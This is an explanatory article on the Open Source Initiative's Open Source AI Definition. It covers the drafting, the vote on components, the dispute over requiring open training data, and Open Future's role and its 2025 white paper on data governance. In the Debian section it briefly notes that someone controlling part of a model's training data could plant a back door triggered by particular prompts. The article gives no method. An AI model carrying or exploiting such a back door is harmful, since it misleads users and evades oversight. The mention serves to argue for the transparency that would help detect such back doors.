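# Alek Tarkowski, Open Future and the Open Source AI Definition

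## How the Open Source AI Definition was written and what Open Future contributed

The Open Source AI Definition is a standard for deciding which artificial intelligence systems count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation behind the long-standing definition of open source software, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Developers can meet the standard without publishing a system's training data, which was the most disputed point during drafting.

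Open Future is a European think tank that grew out of the open movement, the loose alliance of people who promote the free sharing of software, knowledge and culture. Its director of strategy, Alek Tarkowski, is a sociologist with a doctorate from the Polish Academy of Sciences. He has advised the Polish prime minister on strategy and sat on the board of Creative Commons, which maintains the best-known open licences for texts and images. He joined the OSI's discussions in August 2022. His colleague Paul Keller appears only once in the OSI's account of the process, as a participant in a workshop on training data in Paris in October 2024.

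### Why the software definition does not carry over

Free software is defined by four freedoms: anyone may use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. A licence alone does not secure these freedoms, because computers run binary files that people can barely read. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the binary. The software definition therefore requires the source code, as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Someone who has the source code and permission to use it can exercise all four freedoms.

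A machine-learning model has no such text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. In its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OpenForum Europe said that models differ from software mainly because they have no human-written form and because the data behind them brings legal and technical problems that developers can seldom control.

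Developers need different things depending on how they want to change a model. For some purposes the weights are enough, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) starts from them. Someone who wants to trace a bias to its origin, or to retrain the model without a certain source, needs to know a lot about the data. The OSI's main objective from 2022 on was to work out what "preferred form" means for AI.

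### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's definition repeats the four freedoms almost word for word, replacing "program" with "system". Access to the preferred form for modification is a precondition for exercising them. For machine learning, this form consists of parameters, code and data information.

The parameters must be available under terms that the OSI approves. The code must be complete, covering both training and running the system, and must specify in full how the developer processed and filtered the data. It needs an OSI-approved licence. Data information is the unusual element. The developer must describe the training data in enough detail "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", and must provide:

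1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, with its provenance, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered;
2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it;
3. a list of all training data that third parties supply and where to get it, even if they charge a fee.

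A hospital's patient records would fall under only the first item, while a crawl of the public web would fall under the first and second. The developer doesn't have to release the data in either case, but does have to release the code that processed it.

Under the definition, a developer who advertises only "open source weights" must still provide the data information and the code used to produce them, so releasing the weights alone does not qualify. The OSI did not specify which legal instrument should make the parameters freely available, because it is unsettled whether numbers produced by training need a licence at all.

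The data clause became stricter over successive drafts. Draft 0.0.6, of March 2024, called for "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained" but didn't specify what that information should enable anyone to do. In the forum thread *The data requirement*, one participant pointed out that the wording came from the EU's AI Act, where Open Future had already criticised it for not going far enough. The Open Source Initiative's draft 0.0.8 added that a skilled person should be able to recreate the system "using the same or similar data", but gave its list of details only as an example. Version 1.0 drops the phrase about similar data and states that the details "must" be included. It doesn't define how to measure whether a system is "substantially equivalent", so reviewers have to judge that themselves.

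### Podcasts, panels and webinars, 2022–2023

The OSI began work on the definition in the summer of 2022 with a podcast series, *Deep Dive: AI*. Tarkowski was the guest on *Episode 2*, dated 23 August, and spent much of it discussing automated decisions by public bodies. One of his examples was a Polish system for unemployment benefits. People suspected that it contained AI, but an investigation found ten questions and an algorithm simple enough for a spreadsheet. Tarkowski agreed with his host that neural networks are far harder to inspect.

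He added that most AI systems already ran on open code, and that this had done nothing to make them less opaque or to address their possible harms. He thought the debate showed "the limits of just saying open it up". He wanted to keep the spirit of open source and look for new tools beyond the licence.

Tarkowski's best evidence was the face-recognition datasets that researchers had built from photographs people had shared under Creative Commons licences. One dataset contained about three million pictures. Even where the researchers followed the licence terms, many of those people felt that something had gone wrong, because the datasets' users included military and surveillance companies. Tarkowski did not think law could settle every such case. He called for shared norms and for ordinary people to take part in decisions, as in the British citizen panels on biometric technology.

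On 11 October 2022 Tarkowski returned to the photographs in the OSI's panel *Exploring the business side of AI*. He said it was "too narrow" to ask only whether a dataset complies with copyright. He hoped that the keepers of one dataset would admit past failings, set a high standard and govern the dataset by it, and he preferred self-regulation to legislation here. He was also wary of businesses that wanted exceptions from the AI Act, then still a proposal. Even relief for small firms could be harmful, since the face-recognition company Clearview AI had only around 30 employees. Advocates of open source would have to explain why their general-purpose models should have different rules.

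The OSI concluded from this first round that software licensing could not cover AI. It intended to run a slow drafting process ending in 2025, modelled on the one that produced version 3 of the GPL, a widely used free software licence. Partners objected that companies were already misusing the term and that EU regulators might define it first. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to have the support of developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI, and to come with examples of existing systems that met it. The need for examples made a strict data rule harder to adopt, because few developers had published training data with a clear legal right to do so.

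In September 2023 the OSI ran a series of 18 webinars. Tarkowski and Zuzanna Warso, also of Open Future, gave the one on *Commons-based data governance*. Their abstract put the later controversy on the table a year early: it proposed to discuss "the feasibility of a requirement to openly share any data used" to train open source models. In the talk they set out four principles for governing datasets:

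- share data as openly as possible;
- respect the decisions of the people whom the data describes and of those who created it;
- make the arrangement sustainable, with fair rewards for contributors;
- protect the shared resource from pollution and bias.

The first two principles can conflict. If creators may refuse, some data will stay closed, so the principles are hard to reconcile with a duty to publish everything. Data still matters under these principles. In *Talk on Commons-based AI dataset governance for OSI* (2023), a short notice of the webinar, Open Future said that it was taking part in the OSI's initiative and that strong standards for data sharing belonged in a community standard for open source AI. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) later expanded the four principles to six.

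### The vote on components

In the autumn of 2023 the OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run what it called co-design, in which the people affected by the definition would help draft it. Workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa settled the wording of the four freedoms, but the discussion then stalled over data.

To move the process forward, the OSI asked practitioners a narrower question in February 2024: which components must be open before someone can use, study, modify and share a system? Four groups, with 32 listed members in total, each examined one system: Meta's language model Llama 2; BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration; Pythia, a set of language models from the research group EleutherAI; and OpenCV, a computer vision library. Members voted on whether each of these four freedoms required each component on a list taken from the Linux Foundation's Model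 Openness Framework.

The OSI ranked the components by how their totals compared with the average. It rated training and inference code, model architecture, parameters and supporting libraries "required", and the code for preparing data "likely required". Training datasets were one step lower, at "maybe required", along with testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper. The OSI then made the "required" and "likely required" components mandatory. It said it drew this line "arbitrarily", to test whether a definition without compulsory datasets could still exclude systems that were clearly not open source.

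In September 2024 Sam Johnston, a critic of the draft who had his own open source AI project, counted the votes again. He found 28 for training datasets, whereas an OSI representative had reported 20 in the forum thread *We heard you*.

| Votes to require training datasets | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia group | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
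| OpenCV group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM group | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Johnston's total | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| OSI's tally | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The gap came from negative votes. Only the Llama 2 group could mark a component as minus one, and the OSI subtracted those marks from the other groups' totals as well. Two of that group's eight members worked for Meta. The OSI's *Report on working group recommendations* explains that it deliberately placed one or two creators or advisers of the system in each group for their expertise. According to Johnston, a Meta lawyer in the group always voted against requiring data, and another participant suggested that Meta had exploited the process.

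A badly designed ballot explains the figures better. Johnston counted 92 negative votes across all components. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in Paris who wanted training data to be mandatory, cast 49 of them and was astonished when he heard the count.

In a later post in *We heard you*, the OSI conceded that Johnston was right, said that the negative votes should have counted as zero, and apologised. It has since maintained that the corrected count gives the same result. Johnston's own totals partly support this. They average just under 20 votes per component, and the "maybe" band ran up to one and a half times the average, so 28 still falls within it. But when he had a clustering algorithm split the components into two groups, training datasets fell in the required group, so the outcome depended on the cut-off at least as much as on the miscount.

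Zacchiroli thought the quarrel over arithmetic was mostly a distraction. He said the groups had been split about evenly on data, and that the OSI was entitled to make a political decision so long as it did not present it as the groups' consensus. The 15 votes on the freedom to study, from groups with 32 members, support his account of the split. The OSI agreed in the same thread that there had been no consensus and called the result a working hypothesis. It had sounded more certain in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, its defence of draft 0.0.8, which presented the data clause as a solution that "came out of the co-design process".

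### Thirteen systems under review

Volunteers tested the hypothesis from May to July 2024 by checking 13 systems against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. Most never finished because they could not find public documents showing whether the required components were available and on what terms. The OSI took this as a reason to keep approving licences, as it does for software, instead of certifying individual AI systems, since only a system's makers can readily list its components and legal terms.

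| Result published by the OSI | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

Three systems on the list of reviews (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published result, while StarCoder2 has a result but no listed reviewer. LLM360 certified its own models. Falcon's place is doubtful because the OSI, in defending draft 0.0.8, had said that Falcon would fail under any licence because it lacked data information. The table is a weak basis for calling any of these models compliant today, both because of these problems and because it records a trial run on drafts with looser wording than version 1.0.

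The exercise was an even weaker test of the data clause. The OSI had asked whether the rule would admit Pythia and exclude Llama, Grok and Phi, and it did. But sorting familiar systems the way the OSI hoped does not show that anyone can study or rebuild a system from data information alone. The OSI noticed that the developers who released their training and data-processing code were also the ones who released their datasets, so the disputed case, in which a developer describes the data thoroughly but withholds it, hardly came up.

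### Last drafts and release

By August 2024 the OSI had settled its position. In its announcement of draft 0.0.9, it called training data "a benefit, not a requirement", arguing that a finished model has already learned from the data.

Tarkowski commented on that draft in the forum thread *Welcome diverse approaches to training data within a unified Open Source AI Definition*. Another participant had proposed letting developers require that later versions of their system use only openly licensed data. Tarkowski found the idea interesting but doubted that it could be achieved through traditional copyleft, which requires people to share modified versions on the same terms. His main point was that nobody had yet set a standard for how data should be governed, made available and used. He therefore thought it would not be enough to revive the dormant Open Definition, which does for content and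 data what the OSI's older definition does for code. He did not ask the OSI to make datasets compulsory.

The OSI counted Open Future among the organisations with which it was "constantly in touch", and planned events on data governance with it. Tarkowski's largest task, which grew out of this work on data governance, was drafting the white paper on training data that participants discussed at the Paris workshop, two and a half weeks before the definition's release. Neither he nor Keller is on the published lists of working-group members and system reviewers, and in its account the OSI does not credit any clause of the definition to Open Future. After the release, Tarkowski continued to work with the OSI. He served on the programme committee of its data governance conference in October 2025 and spoke on the first day, according to the schedule in the OSI's *Deep Dive* (2025).

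When version 1.0 came out, the OSI published a list of endorsers that included EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg and OpenForum Europe, but not Open Future. The think tank published its assessment separately in November 2024, in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness in AI*.

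## Must the training data be open? The critics' case and Open Future's judgement

The OSI's definition requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it. Systems trained on scraped web pages or patient records can therefore qualify, but users have less to work with. If the OSI had required open data, anyone could have taken a qualifying system apart and rebuilt it, but few systems would have qualified. Open Future called the decision not to require open data "both pragmatic and contentious".

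### Why critics call the data the source

Bruce Perens wrote the original open source definition and co-founded the OSI. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reported that Perens regards training data as the source code of an AI system. On that view, the OSI needed only a procedure for applying its old definition to AI. Perens also feared that once AI had its own version of "open source", companies might start writing their own versions too.

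Paul Barker argued in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose* that the freedoms to study and modify require the complete training data, under an open licence, and not just a description of it. Training on similar but not identical data produces different weights. Suppose a researcher retrains a model on a reconstructed dataset, leaving out one source to see how the model would behave without it. Any change in behaviour may come from the missing source or from errors in the reconstruction, and the researcher can't tell which.

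He had presented the argument in a session at OggCamp 2024, where most speakers agreed with it. One compared training data to a programmer's private notes, which open source projects don't have to publish. The comparison is weak because training data is used to build the model, while a programmer's notes are not used to compile the software.

Similar objections came from Debian, the volunteer-made operating system whose free software guidelines the OSI adapted for its software definition. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Debian developer Mo Zhou imagined a model that starts showing advertisements. Zhou argued that if the model's training data is hidden, only the original developer can find the cause and produce a clean version, whereas anyone can remove a pop-up window from ordinary software by deleting its code and recompiling.

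That goes a little too far, since further training can change much of a model's behaviour. A contributor to the Debian mailing list made the point more carefully in *Re: Proposal* (2025), granting that weights are enough for some modifications. But weights don't let people audit a model or see how its makers built it, as source code does for a program. The contributor also worried about tampering, because someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can plant a back door that changes the model's answers to particular prompts. Back doors are hard to find even with the data, and finding them without it requires reverse engineering.

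The same contributor had an answer to the claim that a data requirement is unfair where the law forbids sharing. Training a classifier to recognise cats may be a lawful use of other people's photographs, but if nobody may redistribute the labelled photographs, the classifier has no source and is still proprietary software. According to Cassel, the Free Software Foundation reasons the same way about medical systems. It accepts that there can be moral reasons to withhold patient data, and that using such a system may be excusable, but it would still call the system nonfree. The medical example shows that there are useful models whose data must stay private. The critics accept this, so the example doesn't settle the dispute, which is about what to call such models.

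Some opponents of the definition were less sure of the remedy. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, announced that he would run for the OSI's board to repeal the definition. Yet slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025) quote him as not knowing whether publicly available training sets are the only way to respect users' rights. He expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

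Open Future explained that open data advocates see open data as a goal in itself. They consider a definition that doesn't require it a form of openwashing, because it signals that AI can be open while its data stays closed. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that sets a standard for openly shared technology, proposed to keep requiring open training data in that standard.

### Data for a fee

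Version 1.0 lets a developer use data that third parties sell, provided the developer lists it and names the seller. Sam Johnston criticised this clause in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*. He argued that owners of stock photographs or newspaper archives make their money by selling access, so any licence they grant will be too expensive for most people. He also thought businesses relying on the definition could face lawsuits like the one *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said that data which isn't freely available to everyone "is not the same as 'open source'".

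The clause does leave room for evasion because it sets no limit on the price of the data. A developer could train on an archive that costs millions and still comply by naming the seller. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI compares such data to a part that people must buy for an open hardware design, and concedes that the area "will need careful monitoring".

Johnston offered a compromise that would require the datasets but accept data that anyone can read, even if it carries no open licence. His example was Common Crawl, a free archive of much of the web. Karsten Wade, a long-time open source advocate, made a similar proposal that excluded both paid and unshareable data. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, Johnston wrote that nobody was seriously asking for open licences any more, but Barker and the Free Software Foundation were.

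This compromise would have answered the OSI's objection that open data is too scarce, but not its concern about medicine. One forum participant who liked the idea noted that permission to read public data doesn't include permission to pass it on, so Debian could not host copies. Another replied that Japanese copyright law has allowed AI training on such material since 2009. Both can be right, because the right to train on data is separate from the right to redistribute it.

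### The OSI's reply, and Meta's objection from the other side

The Open Source Initiative denies that training data corresponds to source code. Anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its code, whereas even the makers of a language model struggle to repeat its training exactly. Developers who want to change a finished model don't necessarily go back to the data.

The OSI's other argument is legal. Laws that permit training on a work often restrict sharing copies of it, privacy rules protect health records, and communities guard Indigenous knowledge in ways that don't fit open licences. What counts as public domain also varies by country. The OSI says a strict rule requiring open training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

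Its account of how developers work is largely true, but it also supports a looser standard than the OSI's own. The OSPO Alliance slides raise this objection. They say that people have made thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama models, with new capabilities, without needing the training or data-processing code, and that none of the top commercial releases fit the definition. *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (The Verge, 2024) predicted a clash with Meta, and Meta did publicly reject the definition.

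The OSI wants "modify" to mean more than fine-tuning. If it meant only that, Meta would have the stronger argument. The OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that the standard should meaningfully give developers "the right to fork", which is the right to take a system in a new direction without asking its makers. The OSI's examples of forks include retraining a system without its private data, and if forking includes rebuilding a system, the data matters again. The OSI promises that outsiders can fork a system with "the same information as the original developers", but a critic in the forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* replied that the information those developers had was the data.

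The OSI tried to close this gap with an analogy. In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, it pointed out that the text editor Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's closed libraries. It argued that a bone-cancer detector trained on private X-rays would be similar, because another hospital could follow the recipe with its own images and get a slightly different system. Johnston answered that training data determines what a model does, whereas a closed library doesn't determine what Emacs is. He is right about the analogy. The hospital example still has some force, because a recipe that works on new patients may be more useful to a second hospital than the first one's records. But with the recipe alone, the second hospital can build a similar system and still can't check the original.

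### What the text requires and what the OSI says it requires

The OSI has repeatedly described its definition as stricter than the text makes it. Before the release, it summed up its solution as "Require all the data that is legally shareable". In November 2024, Hinds included "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute" in the preferred form for modification. About a year after the release, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, by the OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, listed three requirements: the weights, the code and the "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)".

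The text contains no such rule. For data, it requires developers to provide only the description and the two lists. But the FAQ says of open training data: "This must be shared."

Suppose a company pays its staff to write 100,000 questions and answers, owns all the rights, and trains a model on them. Under the text of version 1.0, it may keep them private if it describes them in the required detail. According to Maffulli, it must publish them because no law prevents it from doing so. A reviewer has to know which reading applies, and the text is the safer guide because, as Johnston noted of an earlier draft, an FAQ cannot change the definition it explains.

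Some readers have already merged the two. *Can We Move Forward with the Open Source AI Definition?* reads version 1.0 and its FAQ together as requiring the release of data where possible, and warns that vendors can find plausible reasons to withhold it. Maffulli's version would be stronger than the text, but reviewers would have to judge claims that release is legally impossible, often under several countries' laws.

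### Tarkowski on Llama 2

Tarkowski had addressed these questions more than a year before the release. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source. The next month, in Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), he examined its terms and concluded that Meta should not use the phrase.

Three parts of the licence broke the existing standard:

- an acceptable use policy ruled out certain purposes, such as unlawful activity and intentional deception;
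- companies whose services had more than 700 million users when Llama 2 came out got no licence under the standard terms;
- nobody could use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

Tarkowski objected to some of these restrictions more than others. He thought a future standard could include use limits, since they might reconcile open release with responsible development. He could also see why a small project might adopt a size limit to protect a commons, because large companies have long profited from shared resources without giving back, but Meta was using its limit to protect itself. He saw no similar case for the ban on improving other models, which he expected to harm research into open models.

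Meta's paper on the first Llama listed the sources of its training data, while the one on Llama 2 mentioned only "a new mix of publicly available data". Tarkowski inferred that Meta now saw its training data as a liability. Open source standards had never covered data, so he did not treat this secrecy as a reason to deny Llama 2 the label, but he wanted any new standard to require transparency about training data. Mozilla had suggested also requiring developers to release the data. Tarkowski wrote that this "might be an overly strong standard", because developers can lawfully train on material that carries no open licence.

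### The judgement of November 2024

The OSI had adopted much of what Tarkowski had asked for by the time he and Keller assessed version 1.0. They praised the data information clause as a clear minimum for transparency and took Meta's rejection of the definition as a sign that it was already putting pressure on companies. They wrote that leaving out an open data requirement was "the correct choice" from the developers' standpoint, because openly licensed material was too limited for training large models and developers had said that they didn't need open data to modify a system. Open Future attributed this last view to the OSI's volunteer working group, but the groups had been about evenly split.

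According to the same analysis, training data has the best claim of any part of an AI system to be called its source. The two judgements are compatible because the "preferred form for modification" is what a developer would work on, whereas the "source" is what the finished system comes from. In software, source code is both. In AI the two differ, and Tarkowski and Keller argue that "open source" can therefore apply only by analogy, with data as the closest match to source code.

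Since 2023, Tarkowski had changed his position only on which systems should be called open source. He still wanted data transparency as a minimum, and he still doubted that developers could work under a strict open data rule. In 2023, he did not think hidden data disqualified a model from being called open source. Now he and Keller would have preferred to keep the term for systems whose data is open. They named three ways the OSI could have eased the dispute.

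The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes according to how much their developers release, and data sharing is a key difference between them. The OSI wanted a single threshold so that anyone could say whether a system complies. OpenForum Europe defended that decision on principle, arguing that users either have the four freedoms or they don't, and that talk of degrees blurs the test. There is also a practical argument for a single threshold, because regulators need to know which systems get special treatment. Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2 expected the definition to matter mainly to them when he discussed a late draft in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*.

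A single threshold can coexist with tiers. The OSI calls its definition a floor and invites others to build stricter rules on top, as Debian does for software. But a developer who meets the definition can already use the term "open source" and gains nothing more from the OSI by publishing the training data. Tiers would give that developer a reason to publish it.

**Open data as an optional route.** The OSI could have named open sharing as one way of meeting the data transparency requirement. This would have had almost no downside, since no system would have failed as a result, but it would have achieved little beyond recognising open sharing. A published dataset doesn't by itself show how its makers selected or labelled the contents, so they would still have to write most of the description.

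Tarkowski and Keller would have kept "open source" for systems with openly licensed data. They would have given systems that met the Definition another name, to show how close they were to "what many observers call open weights models". This is their most ambitious proposal, but the comparison with open weights models is inaccurate.

| | Typical open-weight model | System that meets version 1.0 | System that also has open data |
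|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use for any purpose | Depends on the licence | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training and data-processing code | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Full description and listing of the data | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| The data itself, under an open licence | No | Not required | Yes |

Llama is the best-known family of open-weight models, and in the same analysis Open Future praises the definition for excluding it. A name that suggested open weights would hide the requirements that Open Future admired and give developers no credit for publishing their code and documenting their data. Systems that meet the definition without open data would therefore need a third name.

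Reserving "open source" for systems with open data doesn't depend on that comparison, but it has another drawback. Ai2's OLMo is a standard example of a fully open model, yet Lambert wrote that only part of Dolma, the dataset Ai2 built for it, is free of doubts about copyright and personal data. A rule requiring open licences for all the data could exclude OLMo, while Johnston's compromise would probably allow it. The OSI also had a reason to keep the name, because the EU's AI Act uses "open source" without requiring open data.

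### How people have used the definition since

The dispute continued after the release. FOSS Force (2025) went back to Perens and to Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, and neither had changed their mind. Perens said that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority and that openwashing, which the definition was meant to reduce, was still the main problem. Brock had seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own definition of open source AI, and blamed the OSI for opening the question at all. OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" where it can, and prefers to refer separately to open software, open data or open models.

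Debian came close to a formal ruling. In April 2025 Zhou proposed that models without their original training data should not count as free software or be allowed in the main section of Debian's archive. Eight developers seconded the text, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), and an appendix acknowledged that such models might still meet the OSI's definition. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, before any vote, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that people had had too little time to write alternatives and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Johnston's statement in late 2024 that Debian had "already" rejected the definition was therefore premature. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), its August 2026 vote on language models concerned contributions written with AI, not training data.

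Mozilla endorsed version 1.0 of the definition and later used it to assess sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It found that none came with the "data recipe" the definition asks for. However, Mozilla mixed up two standards, because the ten criteria printed with the comparison come from the OSI's older software definition, which has no rule on training data. The finding on the data recipe still supports the distinction between open-weight models and models that comply with the definition. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

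The OSI now draws the same distinction in its campaigning. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), it set out to teach policymakers, producers and users what "open weights" and "open source" each mean for the four freedoms. Two years after the definition's release, it also began a series of public meetings on the definition's future, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

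## Sharing and governing training data: the 2025 white paper

Developers who follow the OSI's definition have to describe their training data, but a description doesn't give anyone more data to train on. Tarkowski addressed the shortage of usable data in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper that Open Future and the OSI published in January 2025. He argued that the shortage holds back open source systems that could otherwise compete with the large companies' products. He attributed it to weak incentives for sharing, too little public investment, and a lack of ways to control how others reuse data.

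### Two days in Paris

Tarkowski wrote a first draft in September 2024, and the workshop's participants commented on it. From their comments came three topics to work on, which were dataset design, licensing, and regulation. According to the Open Source Initiative, 18 experts from 15 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 October to work on them. They spent the first day writing suggestions for each topic and type of data, then voted on priorities. On the second day, small groups turned these suggestions into specific proposals. Tarkowski and Keller worked the results into the paper, and participants commented again in early November.

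The participants knew the field and included people from Common Crawl, Creative Commons and EleutherAI, who had built the datasets or written the licences under discussion. Their recommendations were informed, but nobody tried them on a real dataset, so there was no evidence from the workshop that they work. Nobody on the list came from a news publisher or a hospital. Tarkowski acknowledges that the group paid more attention to data that anyone can already reach than to private and paid-for data, which had caused much of the trouble in the dispute over the definition.

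### Four types of data

Tarkowski sorts data by how people can get it:

- open data, which anyone may use and share without restriction, such as the maps of OpenStreetMap;
- public data, which anyone can reach without special permission, such as Common Crawl;
- obtainable data, which people get through a licensing deal, a subscription or a permission, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs;
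- unshareable data, which privacy law, contracts or proprietary rights keep confidential.

Suppose a developer trains one system on OpenStreetMap, Common Crawl, ImageNet and a hospital's patient records. The definition's data information clause treats these sources differently. Tarkowski did not write separate rules for each type of data, so the last column applies his general recommendations to the example.

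| Part of the training set | What the definition requires | What the white paper would add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap (open) | A description, a listing and where to get it | A provenance record in a standard format; a way to give something back to the mappers |
| Common Crawl (public) | A description, a listing and where to get it | Respect for website owners' wishes about AI training; a public archive, because web pages disappear |
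| ImageNet (obtainable) | A description, a listing and where to get it, even for a fee | A steward who looks after the collection and enforces its terms |
| Hospital records (unshareable) | A description | Checks on patients' consent to reuse; anonymisation; a trusted institution that could offer controlled access |

A developer could ignore all the additions in the last column and the system would still meet the definition. The addition for the hospital records is the most valuable. If a trusted institution held the records, it might let outside researchers test the system against them without releasing them, which a description alone doesn't make possible.

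### From open data to data commons

Tarkowski wants people to ask how they can share as much data as possible under whatever restrictions are necessary, whereas advocates of open data ask whether a dataset can be open. He calls the whole range of arrangements, from open data to conditional access, a data commons. One common condition is that anyone who improves the data must share the improved version.

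He argues that conditions could bring in data that owners would otherwise withhold. Owners are already withdrawing data. He cites a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where datasets come from, which found a sharp rise in websites that block AI crawlers. Communities with little power have reason to fear that large companies will exploit whatever they share. But if they all hold back, everyone, including them, will have less open source AI.

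Tarkowski admits that few data commons have started and even fewer have grown large. He also sees only "a fine line" between gated sharing and closed ownership, but he offers no simple, standard test for telling a commons from a company that sells access. This is a serious weakness, because open licences spread partly by being simple and standard. He does say that the main task ahead is finding simple mechanisms people can copy.

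The second shift concerns who has a say over training data. Tarkowski thinks developers tend to see any text or image as a supply of tokens, the small units into which a language model divides its input. He wants them to share obligations and benefits with the people who collect and curate data, the people it describes, and the general public, and to accept that a community may have good reasons to keep its data out of training. In return for their data, contributors could expect models that serve their needs, such as InkubaLM, a small model for five African languages.

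The appeal of this approach depends on local law. In the forum thread for the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Reimagining data for Open Source AI*, Shuji Sado predicted little interest in Japan, where developers don't need permission to train on copyrighted works. He also pointed out that the paper had no noteworthy recommendations on synthetic data, which is generated by AI models and increasingly used for training. The OSI accepted both points in its reply.

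### Preference signals, stewards and reciprocity

Preference signals let owners state how others may use their data for AI training. The best-known example is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a website's operator wants crawlers to leave alone. Tarkowski wants a more precise vocabulary that separates crawling for AI training from other kinds of crawling. He also wants signals for communities, not just individuals, and points to the licence that the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media wrote.

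Tarkowski says that robots.txt works across the open web, but he concedes that it is unclear how anyone could enforce signals that don't rest on copyright. If enough people opt out, a dataset meant to represent a population no longer does. Refusals are also hard to track. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Building digital public goods* (2025), Roberto Di Cosmo of Software Heritage, an archive of source code, described how difficult it is to trace who owns code, recognise its licence and handle requests to remove it.

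Tarkowski would give that work to data stewards. A steward prepares and maintains a dataset, makes it easier to share, and protects the people with rights in it. Stewards might also pursue licence violations collectively, as collecting societies do for musicians. His examples of stewards include Common Crawl and MIDATA, a health data cooperative. The Dutch national library had taken on part of the role before the white paper appeared. It has been on the content board of GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, since 2024 and has supplied the project with out-of-copyright Dutch texts, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026).

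Reciprocity means that those who profit from shared data return some of the value. Copyleft used to secure this, but training turns texts into parameters, and a licence condition on the texts may not apply to the parameters. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the corpus excludes all share-alike text as a precaution, on the assumption that a model trained on such text is a derivative work and would have to carry the same licence. Keller considers this assumption "almost certainly not true".

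If GPT-NL's makers are right, developers who want to sell their models will avoid share-alike text, and if Keller is right, they can train on it without sharing the model. Copyleft disappoints contributors in both cases, so the white paper considers data trusts, cooperatives, compulsory licences with payment, and levies, with exceptions for research and nonprofits. Tarkowski does not choose among them. Keller has since applied the idea to museums and libraries, arguing on Open Future's blog that conditional access to heritage data is about reciprocity, not control.

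The paper deals with three other areas:

- data preparation, which includes provenance records, anonymisation and labelling;
- the environment, where the participants had few ideas beyond sharing web crawls so that fewer companies repeat them;
- public policy, where governments could buy new open datasets, prepare their own data for AI, archive public web pages and require more transparency about training data.

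Later evidence supports the emphasis on preparation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.5% of datasets with a permissive label included the full licence text. Of the applications that relied on at least one such dataset or model, only 6.38% kept any notice from the original rights holders. Without the licence text, users have little to check a label against, though the label may still be correct.

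### Can open data alone support a large model?

In defense of the OSI's approach, an article on All Things Open argued that compulsory open data would permanently limit open source AI to smaller datasets and rule out systems built on medical records. Researchers can test the first claim by experiment, but the second is true almost by definition, since no amount of open text can replace private records.

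The best test so far comes from Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, code and Wikipedia. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that allow any use, including commercial use. They left out sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted works under licences they have no right to grant.

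The researchers first trained small models in the same way on equal amounts of text from different collections. On every test, their collection beat three earlier ones that aimed to use only openly licensed text. But FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The open collection was ahead on science and academic knowledge but behind on everyday common sense, perhaps because it contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

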